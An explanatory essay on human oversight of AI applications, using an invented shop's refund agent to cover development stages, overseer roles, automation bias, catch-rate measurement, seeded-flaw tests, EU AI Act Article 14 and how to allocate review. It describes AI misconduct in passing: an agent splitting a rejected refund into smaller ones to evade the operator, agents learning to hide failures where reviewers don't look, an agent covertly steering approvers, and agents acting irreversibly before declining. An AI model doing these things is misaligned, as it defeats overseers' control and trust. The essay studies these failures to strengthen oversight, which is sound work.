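# Human oversight tooling across the lifecycle of AI application development

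## The stages of building an AI application and the people who oversee them

An AI application is a software system that uses one or more AI models to support or automate tasks in an organisation's work. Examples include a chatbot that answers a shop's customers and a program that prepares insurance approvals for a clinic. People build these systems in stages, starting with the choice of a task and continuing long after launch. Human oversight means observing what the system does or how colleagues are building it, judging it, and changing it, and this can happen at every stage. Oversight tooling is the software and procedures that make this practical, such as a screen for approving payments, a viewer for conversation logs, a form for correcting wrong answers, or a rule that a named person must decide whether each version goes live.

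### Models and applications

An AI model is a program that developers create largely by training, in which a learning procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program's outputs fit the training examples. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared definitions from research, law and technical standards. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, the structure in which those parameters combine. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software.

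Developing a leading general-purpose model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report, and the first phase of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Most application teams instead start from a model that somebody else has trained. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the builders of 20 systems already in use or on trial, and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models with no further training.

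An application team usually cannot alter the model's parameters, but it can alter almost everything around them, and courts may hold it responsible for those changes. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app named AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. In another case they describe, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures, although these could not undo any effect the data may already have had on the model.

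### A refund agent

The running example is an invented online shop for household goods that receives about 2,000 customer conversations a day, perhaps 300 of which involve a refund. The shop rents a general-purpose model and uses it to build a customer-support agent that answers questions and can issue refunds.

The agent's prompt is the text given to the model, which consists of the shop's standing instructions and the customer's message. To change the model itself, the shop could try fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good replies from past conversations. The agent also has four tools, which are functions in the shop's software. They search the help pages, look up an order, pay a refund, and pass the conversation to a member of staff. A tool call is model output that requests one of these functions and fills in the details.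 The surrounding software then carries out the request.

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps. *Sapien* (2026) describes the usual loop. The software gives the model the task and the history so far, the model either makes the next tool call or ends the task, and the software runs the call and adds the result to the history. For example, when a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent looks up the order, searches the returns policy, refunds €35 and writes a reply. The customer sees only the reply, though the agent has already moved money by then.

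The word "agent" is used loosely, and the European Commission points out that it has no legal definition under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as acting "with little to no human oversight". Most companies supervised their agents more closely than that in 2025. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68 per cent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the share may well be lower now.

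### The six stages

*Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025) notes that no way of dividing a project into stages is universally accepted, though the same kinds of work recur across the competing divisions. Six stages are enough to cover each major decision.

During task selection, a team decides whether an AI system should do a job and what result would make the effort worthwhile. The team writes a short case covering the task, the expected benefit and the harms that would rule the project out. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework developed from workshops with companies and public agencies, calls this a value hypothesis and recommends that teams decide how to measure it before they build. It also describes a recurring pattern of projects that work well in demonstrations and then fail in production. In the shop, the head of customer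 service has to decide whether the agent should handle refunds or only answer questions.

In the design stage, the team turns the chosen task into a specification. It picks a model, writes the prompt, chooses the tools and decides where a person takes part. Pan and colleagues found that people did most of this themselves. Of the teams surveyed, 79 per cent wrote their prompts by hand or drafted them with a model's help, and 16 of the 20 systems in the interviews followed a workflow that people had defined in advance. At the shop, someone must specify whether the agent refunds the customer, refuses or passes the case to staff when the courier's record shows a delivery and the customer denies it.

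For an application, training means adapting an existing model. People collect and label examples, correct outputs and compare answers. This produces a record of human judgment and sometimes a fine-tuned model. Many teams never fine-tune, because it takes work and they may have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changes, but they still need the examples for prompts and tests. Jönsson and colleagues draw attention to an easily missed choice between data that reflect past practice and data that reflect what the organisation now thinks right. If the shop's staff used to give refunds more readily to customers who shouted, an experienced support worker has to decide whether to include those cases in the examples.

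At the testing stage, the team gathers evidence about a particular version of the application. At the release gate, a named person or group uses stated evidence to decide whether that version is good enough to release. The team keeps the test cases, the results, and a record of the decision. The evidence is often thin. Three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no curated set of tasks with expected answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring in production, or trying two versions side by side. If the refund agent pays 4 undeserved refunds in 1,000 test conversations, the release approver has to decide whether that rate is acceptable for the shop.

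At deployment, the team releases the version to real customers. The team decides what the system may do without approval, who monitors it, and how to stop it. The result is a live service with permissions and logs. Teams in the interviews limited the risk by giving agents read-only access or by releasing first to their own employees. The shop's operations manager lets the agent pay refunds of up to €50 on its own, while larger refunds require a member of staff.

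Upgrading covers every later change, such as when the shop rewrites its returns policy or the supplier releases a new version of the model. It produces a new version of the application and a record of what changed and why. A better model does not always make a better application, because teams develop their prompts and tests around the old model's behavior. Pan and colleagues found teams running an old model alongside the new one for this reason. In November, the shop's product owner must decide whether to switch to the supplier's new model before the Christmas rush or wait until January.

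Real projects do not move through these stages in a straight line. Jönsson and colleagues treat the thresholds between stages as provisional, because a team learns the true value of an application only once people use it, and they give the most weight to evidence that arrives late. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, drew on developers' diaries from one chatbot project and interviews with eight experts, and concluded that oversight is more a recurring task across the lifecycle than a single checkpoint. The sample is small, but the refund agent shows why the conclusion is plausible. Suppose that, according to the logs, customers whose orders came in two parcels sometimes get two full refunds. The engineer can lower the €50 limit today, but a lasting repair requires a new rule in the specification and new test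 cases. If the fault keeps coming back, the head of customer service may stop the agent from handling refunds altogether.

### Forms of human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their judgment, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given somebody the job, so a colleague who happens to notice an odd reply doesn't count. Intervention ranges from correcting a single output to redesigning or retraining the system, so oversight of a live service can extend to the earlier stages of development.

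People who oversee an AI system are commonly described as "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by cause and effect rather than by position. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without them, and on the loop if it runs by default but they can stop or change it. For example, a member of staff is in the loop if a €200 refund waits for their click, and would be on the loop if a €40 refund appeared on their screen for ten minutes, during which they could cancel it. If they went to lunch, every large refund would stop and every small one would go through, yet older scales of automation place the two arrangements next to each other, as if they differed by a small degree.

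In after-the-fact audit, which is slower, a reviewer reads records of what the system has already done and changes how it will behave in future. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for a term as they read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The course used their feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. Baum and Laux distinguish audit from live supervision by whether the reviewer can act before the output takes effect, however long the delay. If the shop holds a night's refunds and a person checks them in the morning before the money leaves, that is still live supervision.

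People can also act before the system runs by deciding what it may do, as with the €50 limit and the list of four tools. Whoever sets the limit must judge whether all the refunds the agent could make under it are acceptable, rather than judging a single refund as someone intervening live would. Baum and Laux count such limits as oversight only if people can revise them after seeing how the system behaves; they consider a choice that nobody can revisit ordinary design. They expect this form of oversight to matter more for agents, which can act too fast and in too many places for a person to catch each step. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too quickly for a driver to intervene, though someone can adjust beforehand how readily it activates.

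Sources disagree about whether a person who must approve an AI system's outputs counts as an overseer. Baum and Laux say the role alone does not make someone an overseer, because a person who must approve every output is part of the process, and one who approves without looking oversees nothing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term more broadly, for any mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour, and they treat the human in the loop as a common way of providing it. The broader usage suits people who build applications, because approval screens are among the tools they have to design. They should still keep the narrower usage in mind, because an approval step on a diagram is no evidence that anyone is judging the outputs. European law contains both ideas. On Baum and Laux's reading, the EU's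 data protection rules concern whether a human took part in a decision, whereas the AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives a postponed starting date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III.

Most organisations will want a mixture of these forms of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining them according to the stakes, with individual approval for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people, live monitoring for the rest, and a review of overall results across all cases. The shop's arrangement is a rough version of this.

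### The overseers

An overseer is a person with both the task and the authority to oversee. Seven roles recur in application work, differing in what they can see and change. In the shop, they divide roughly as follows.

| Role | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner, who answers for the application's purpose and value | Costs, complaint totals, share of conversations resolved | The agent's task, its priorities, the timing of upgrades |
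| Domain expert, here an experienced support worker | Whether a reply fits the returns policy and good practice | The written rules, the example answers, the test cases |
| Engineer | Prompts, code, the full record of tool calls | The prompt, the tools, the model version, limits in the software |
| Annotator, who labels or compares outputs | Single items, often without the customer's history | The labels that feed training and testing |
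| Release approver | Test results and the list of known faults | Whether a version goes live |
| Operator, on shift with the live service | Current conversations and refunds awaiting approval | One refund or one conversation; in an emergency, whether the agent keeps running |
| Affected user, the customer | Their own conversation and their own money | Nothing directly; they can complain, appeal or ask for a person |

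Unlike the others in the table, the customer has neither the task of overseeing the application nor the authority to do so. They are included because they may be the first to know that a refund never arrived, but a complaint reaches the shop only if somebody has built a channel for it. Larger organisations add compliance and legal staff, who can insist on changes that the product owner would rather put off.

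These are roles, and one person may hold several. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes the user, who operates a system to get a job done, from the overseer, who watches over it. With agents, the same person often does both. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the person who sets an agent to work also handles its permission requests. Baum and Laux accept that this is sometimes unavoidable, and suggest adding a second, independent overseer who stands further back and looks at patterns across many cases. Job titles are a poor guide to who can do what. Jönsson and colleagues found that "data scientist" could mean anyone from an analyst who prepares charts to a specialist fit to run a high-risk system.

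The people who notice a problem often can't fix it themselves. The operator who notices the double refunds cannot edit the prompt. The engineer can, but may not know what the returns policy says about split orders, and the domain expert who does know may never see the logs. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) notes that experts often join a project by helping to create reference datasets, and that little research shows how teams use their expertise day to day. The shop therefore needs escalation, a set route for passing a case from the agent to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. The operator escalates the double refunds to the engineer and the domain expert together, and the release approver must then approve the corrected version.

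## What makes human oversight effective and how to measure it

Once a doubtful refund reaches an operator, the shop depends on that person to spot the problem and stop the payment. People in this position easily miss the problems they are there to catch. Decades before language models existed, research on older kinds of automation had explained much of why this happens. A shop can also measure how often its operators miss problems, but the easiest figure to collect, the share of requests they approve, is a poor indicator.

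### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and works out what a person needs to do that reliably. It concludes that four conditions are each necessary and together sufficient for an overseer to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer could lose any one of these while keeping the other three.

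Causal power is the ability to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", which here mostly means being able to stop a payment. Suppose the operator rejects a €200 refund and the agent, still trying to satisfy the customer, pays it as four refunds of €50, each within the agent's own limit. The reject button worked, but the operator had no influence on the result. Sterz and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-option, and they classify a broken stop button the same way. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as real.

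Epistemic access means that operators have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". An operator reviewing a refund request who sees a photograph of a cracked kettle, its €80 price and the agent's one-line summary will probably approve the refund. If the screen doesn't show that the agent refunded the whole order yesterday, when the customer wrote about the other parcel, even a careful operator will approve a second refund. Operators must know enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it, but they don't need to understand how the model works.

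A person has self-control if they "can decide for any path of action in their decision situation" and then carry it out. Sleep deprivation and boredom can both take this away. Sterz and colleagues regard oversight as ineffective when the work is so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. By that standard, an operator who stops reading in the seventh hour of a quiet shift lacks self-control, and whoever schedules the shifts is responsible for fixing the problem.

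The last condition, "intentions that are fitting for their role", fails if the shop pays a bonus for each refund cleared. The operator sees that a claim looks wrong, knows that checking it will take ten minutes, and approves it anyway. Holding operators accountable can make this better or worse. An operator who expects to explain their decisions may pay more attention, but if only overrides require a written report, approving becomes the easier choice.

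These conditions come from conceptual analysis rather than experiment. The first three match a common philosophical account of moral responsibility, so on this view an operator who lacks one of them isn't morally responsible for the loss, even if their job description says they are. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. This result is about participants' perceptions and doesn't show how many crashes a better-placed overseer would prevent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops in which participants helped design oversight work, connects the conditions to job design. For example, stimulating work and some autonomy should help with self-control, and a satisfying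 job makes good intentions more likely.

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a handover, the operator takes over when the agent fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the operator has to notice a bad refund that the agent proposed without indicating any uncertainty. Synergy requires the operator and the agent to do better together than either would alone, so the operator must also let good refunds through.

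An operator could meet all four conditions and still prevent little harm because nobody covers the night shift, and only a measure of results would reveal that. When the results are bad, the shop can use the four conditions to look for the cause. Gaube and colleagues also divide the work among at least three layers: real-time overseers who correct single outputs, developers who look for patterns and redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. An operator who can stop one refund therefore doesn't need the power to rewrite the prompt, as long as someone with that power hears about the problem.

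### Why overseers fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking, even when other evidence contradicts the proposal. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may slip into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A related effect, anchoring, starts as soon as the proposal appears on the screen. A judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend becomes more alert to facts that fit the prediction. Similarly, an operator who reads "refund approved by policy" may become more alert to details in a customer's message that support the refund.

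Training people to resist these habits doesn't solve a deeper problem, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation fade, leaving the operator least prepared when intervention matters most. For example, a support worker who used to settle thirty refunds a day knew what a false claim of non-delivery looked like. After a year of approving the agent's proposals, the same worker has settled hardly any refunds from start to finish, and the cases that still reach them are large and unusual. A colleague hired during that year may never have learned to do this work.

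Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse, and summarize their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user is often also its overseer, and has to judge plans, tool calls and explanations that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests lead to approval fatigue. As support, they cite Anthropic's account of its coding agent Claude Code, among other sources. People then rely on shortcuts. For example, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

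They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a fluent explanation without checking it. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version on it, which favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next reviewer then finds less to question. This can happen without anyone intending it if the developer measures approval when the aim is well-checked work. An agent that can predict which parts of its work reviewers will not inspect might even learn to keep its failures in those parts.

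The evidence for this chain is uneven. Researchers have studied automation bias for a long time, but some of the newer evidence is preliminary or indirect. It includes developers' own accounts of boredom and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task quite different from approving refunds. Measuring the same reviewers' performance before and after several months of working with an agent would provide much stronger evidence. The shop would still be unwise to wait for such a study, because several of the precautions are cheap.

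### Remedies and objections

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six categories. The table gives one or two from each, with a version that would suit the refund agent.

| Category | Remedy | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Have the reviewer record a view before seeing the agent's | For refunds above €200, the operator decides first and then sees the proposal |
| Decision design | Reserve approvals for real judgments and present related actions together | The screen shows every refund on the same order |
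| Behavioural monitoring | Watch for falling review times; plant known errors | An engineer adds a few false refund requests each week |
| Training and exercises | Practise the task without AI | Each support worker settles refunds by hand one morning a week |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks | Nobody approves refunds for more than an hour at a time |
| Role design | Separate the reviewer from anyone who gains by approval | The bonus for refunds cleared disappears |

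Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to partly reduce anchoring, but that people accept such systems less readily. Behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and managers could use the data to rate staff. They recommend combining several remedies, and note that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits keep working even after the overseer's judgment has slipped.

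They also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but that doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Operators at the shop could well get better at reading a screen whose layout stays the same for a year.

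Others expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since many of their own remedies are tools, but they warn that explanations can be wrong and can themselves anchor the operator's judgment. A better interface also can't give a tired operator a break. This seems right, and it means that the product owner and the operations manager have as much to do as the engineer.

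The most far-reaching objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to align AI systems, meaning to make them reliably pursue the goals people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' preferences is a poor way to achieve alignment because users often prefer agreeable, confident answers that discourage checking. They add that some failures arise because a flexible system serves people whose needs conflict. With the refund agent, for example, the customer and the shop both want the money, so even a very well-aligned agent needs somebody to decide what is fair when the returns policy doesn't cover a case.

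### Catch rates and false alarms

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 refund requests and refuses 30, an approval rate of 97 per cent. Ten of the requests were dangerous, meaning that approving them would have lost the shop money to fraud or error. The approval rate is the same whether the operator refused all ten or only one.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
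| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| Catch rate | 100 per cent | 10 per cent |
| False-alarm rate | 2.0 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| Approval rate | 97 per cent | 97 per cent |

The catch rate is the share of dangerous or faulty items that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items the reviewer stops. Operator B does little better than chance, because someone who refused 30 requests at random would catch at least one of the ten about a quarter of the time.

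An override is any case in which the reviewer rejects or changes what the system proposed. Assuming that the agent had proposed to pay all 1,000 requests, both operators have an override rate of 3 per cent. If d is the share of requests that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

override rate = d × c + (1 − d) × f

The shop knows only the left-hand side. Many combinations of the three unknowns on the right give 3 per cent, so the shop can't work out the catch rate by counting overrides. A fall in overrides from 3 per cent to 1 is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the operators may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time also falls, or doesn't rise for harder cases. Either would be a reason to investigate, though operators also get faster with experience.

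False alarms deserve as much attention as misses. Each one delays an honest customer's refund, and an operator could reach a perfect catch rate by refusing every refund. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce its own errors and biases, so their most demanding standard covers harm from intervening as well as harm from the system.

### Seeded-flaw tests

Nobody knows how many real requests are dangerous. In a seeded-flaw test, someone places known faults among the real items, without telling the reviewers which they are, and counts how many the reviewers stop. The engineer at the shop might insert 20 false requests over a month, including second refunds on split orders and claims of non-delivery for parcels that the customer signed for. The software cancels each false request after the operator decides, so no money leaves the shop.

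If the operators stop 16 of the 20 fakes, the measured catch rate is 80 per cent, but with such a small sample the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. With 80 catches out of 100, it narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. A small organisation may need several months to test 100 fakes, because adding too many to the queue at once would make it unlike the job the test is meant to measure.

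The pattern of misses can be more useful than the total. If operators catch every false claim of non-delivery but no double refunds, the screen probably doesn't show something they need. Misses that cluster late in the shift suggest fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues propose using misses to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to aim at it. Operators whose pay depends on the test will learn to recognise the engineer's fakes, which may have little in common with real fraud. The test is also limited to faults that somebody has already imagined.

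Seeded-flaw tests are routine in some other fields. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those from real patients, without being told the results the tester already knows, or face sanctions.

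A November 2026 report by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, proposes similar tests for the people who review AI agents inside the leading AI companies. According to the report, staff at these companies review less than 0.01 per cent of what internal agents do, and other AI systems monitor most of the rest. Apollo has already planted faults to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

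Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change containing a hidden way into the system, across all agent activity and counting how many get through monitoring and human review. The process as a whole can miss many more flaws than the monitor does. Suppose a company plants 100 such changes and its monitor flags 80. Reviewers confirm 60 of those, dismiss the other 20 as harmless, and find 2 of the unflagged changes. The whole process has then missed 38 changes, compared with the 20 that the monitor missed.

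They want the same kind of test for senior staff who approve major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The company would submit deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and report how many the approvers overrode. In a trial they cite, people whose AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour one option chose that option 86 per cent of the time. They propose that government set a reporting standard that covers both these overrides and how long staff take to fix the problems that monitors flag.

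Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how much reviewers detect in ordinary work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. That makes a poor score more informative than a good one. If operators who suspect a test still miss half of the planted refunds, the shop can be fairly sure that it has a problem.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. A shop's refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk, but a similar agent that screened the shop's job applicants would be. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of the requirement. Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to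 health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to do five things:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
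- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide against using it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

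Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final version of the article with their four conditions. The powers to override and interrupt correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, because the law regulates what people do rather than what they want. A provider could meet every requirement and still sell the system to a company that pays its overseers per approval. The article also mentions the system's output but not its input, although an operator who cannot see the customer's photographs will struggle to judge a refund for breakage.

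Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The postponement came with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The Commission's page marks the passages that the new regulation altered, and none are in Article 14, so the duty itself is unchanged. A related duty became weaker. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

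### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether a provider's system can be overseen effectively. In the first, an auditor works through a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has been told about automation bias. In the second, researchers watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly.

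A completed checklist proves little about whether oversight is effective, because an operator can attend a talk on automation bias and then approve the next forty refunds without reading them. Checklists do take little effort, and they can catch clear failures such as a missing stop button. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without testable standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

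Empirical tests directly measure whether oversight is effective, but they are much more expensive than checklists. They require people who know how to run such studies, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, since a new version of the model or a change of staff could make the last result obsolete. These demands would be hardest on small companies. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by calling for an empirical test when a checklist is inconclusive.

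The stakes would be a better trigger for testing. Overseers who cannot stop the system already fail the checklist, so there is no point in testing them further. If they can stop it and a missed fault could seriously hurt someone, the provider or deployer should have to show their catch rate and false-alarm rate, even if the paperwork is in order. A seeded-flaw test is a fairly inexpensive way to measure both, at least for faults that everyone agrees are faults.

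Fairness is harder to test because its definitions conflict, and no system can satisfy them all at once. An engineer can plant a double refund among the day's requests without consulting anyone, but the shop's staff would have to agree on what counts as an unfair refusal before anyone could plant one.

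## Deciding where limited human attention should go

An operator needs about six minutes to check one refund properly, so checking all 300 of the shop's daily refunds would take thirty hours. The shop has one operator with perhaps two hours to spare, so it must choose which refunds that person checks.

### The review-value rule

A simple rule is to review an item when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the item is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong item goes through, d is the reviewer's catch rate and c is the cost of the review. The left-hand side is the loss that a review prevents on average.

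If p = 2 per cent, L = €400 and c = €3 (the price of six minutes of an operator's time), unreviewed refunds lose the shop an average of €8 each. An operator who catches 60 per cent of the bad ones saves an average of €4.80 per refund, which is more than the review costs. If operators click through a long stream of individual actions and catch only 13.6 per cent, the review saves just €1.09. The review breaks even at a catch rate of 37.5 per cent, so a shop that has never measured its operators' catch rate can't tell whether it should pay for these reviews.

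*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the version of this rule that assumes a perfect reviewer. An agent should pass a case to a person when the agent's chance of being right falls below 1 − c/L, which is 99.25 per cent for this refund. A fuller version would also count false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 2 per cent of good refunds, and each wrong refusal costs €20 in apologies and lost business, the review is worth about 39 cents less.

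The larger the possible loss, the less likely an error needs to be for a check to be worthwhile. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, a €400 refund is worth checking once the chance of error passes 1.25 per cent, while a €20 refund is worth checking only above 25 per cent. A single risk threshold for all refunds would therefore waste the operator's time on small ones or miss large ones that are worth checking.

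When more refunds pass the rule than the operator has time to review, the shop should rank them by p × L × d per minute of review. This ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by risk. Suppose 10 per cent of claims for breakage without a photograph are false, at €60 each, but the operator has nothing to examine and catches only 5 per cent of the false ones. Reviewing one of these claims is worth 30 cents on average, even though they are the most suspicious refunds on the list.

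*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes the same argument about language-model outputs in general. In its benchmark, when reviewers could check a fifth of the outputs, ranking by risk and ranking by review value nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value left less exposure after review, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can act on. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) varied both the payoffs and the review budget, which ranged from 5 to 50 per cent of cases. Under one set of payoffs, ranking cases by how much a person's input would improve the decision did better at every budget than ranking them by how close the model was to switching its decision. Under another set, chosen as a control, it had no systematic advantage, so the extra modelling is worthwhile only where reviewers can change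 the outcome.

Reviewing fewer items may also improve detection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues on detecting agents that misbehave covertly. Sending people only selected cases raised detection by about 15 per cent over reviewing everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

The operator must also decide how long to spend on each review. If six minutes catch 60 per cent of bad refunds and another six catch 60 per cent of the remainder, the second six minutes save €1.92 and cost €3, so the operator should stop after the first six. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a model of a reviewer with a queue that accounts for these diminishing returns and for the delay each review causes to the cases behind it. In this model, cases below a certain risk should get no review. A refund that is normally worth checking may not be in a busy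 period, such as the week before Christmas, because the check would delay more cases.

The same applies when several agents ask one person questions, because each answer delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) recommends coordinating the questions centrally and penalizing each one for the attention it uses.

AI reviewers can follow this kind of calculation when given the numbers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), 540 separate sessions of a coding agent checked AI-written drafts. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full 27-minute check was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5 per cent. Almost every reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and the switch between the two came near that break-even rate. These reviewers knew the error rate, which a development team has to estimate.

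### Irreversible losses and poor estimates

L depends on what the shop can undo. It can cancel store credit the next morning, but money paid to a fraudster's card is probably gone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can only be compensated for at a cost, and those with no remedy. The shop can move an action to a different class by changing the agent's tools, for example by holding card refunds overnight before the money leaves, but not by improving the model or prompt.

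An irreversible step early in a task can also prevent later corrections. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) therefore counts everything that follows from the step as part of its harm. If the agent deletes a customer's account as a duplicate and then finds an open claim on it, the shop has lost the evidence for the claim as well as the account.

Average loss is a poor guide when a single loss could close the business. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing €2 million and a one-in-20 chance of losing €400 both cost €20 on average, but the shop can survive only the second loss. If an action could cause a loss like the first, the shop should require approval regardless of the rule's result, or remove the agent's access to the tool.

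The software also has to block the action until it is approved. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and only then said they were declining the task.

Uncertainty about p matters less than a biased estimate of it. If p is equally likely to be 1 or 3 per cent, the rule gives the same answer as for 2 per cent. But if the shop believes p is 2 per cent and it is actually 1, the review is worth only €2.40, which is less than it costs. The rule can also change p, since fraudsters who discover that nobody reviews refund requests under €50 will submit more of them.

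If the shop reviewed only flagged refunds, it would miss that change because it would learn nothing about the rest. Jarmak recommends checking a sample of unflagged cases, including kinds that the monitor is likely to miss, and weighting the results to match the real mix of cases. Checking five random refunds a day would cost the shop €15. Most of those checks would fail the rule individually, but they keep p up to date for the other refunds, and the shop can reuse the operator's verdicts as labels for testing.

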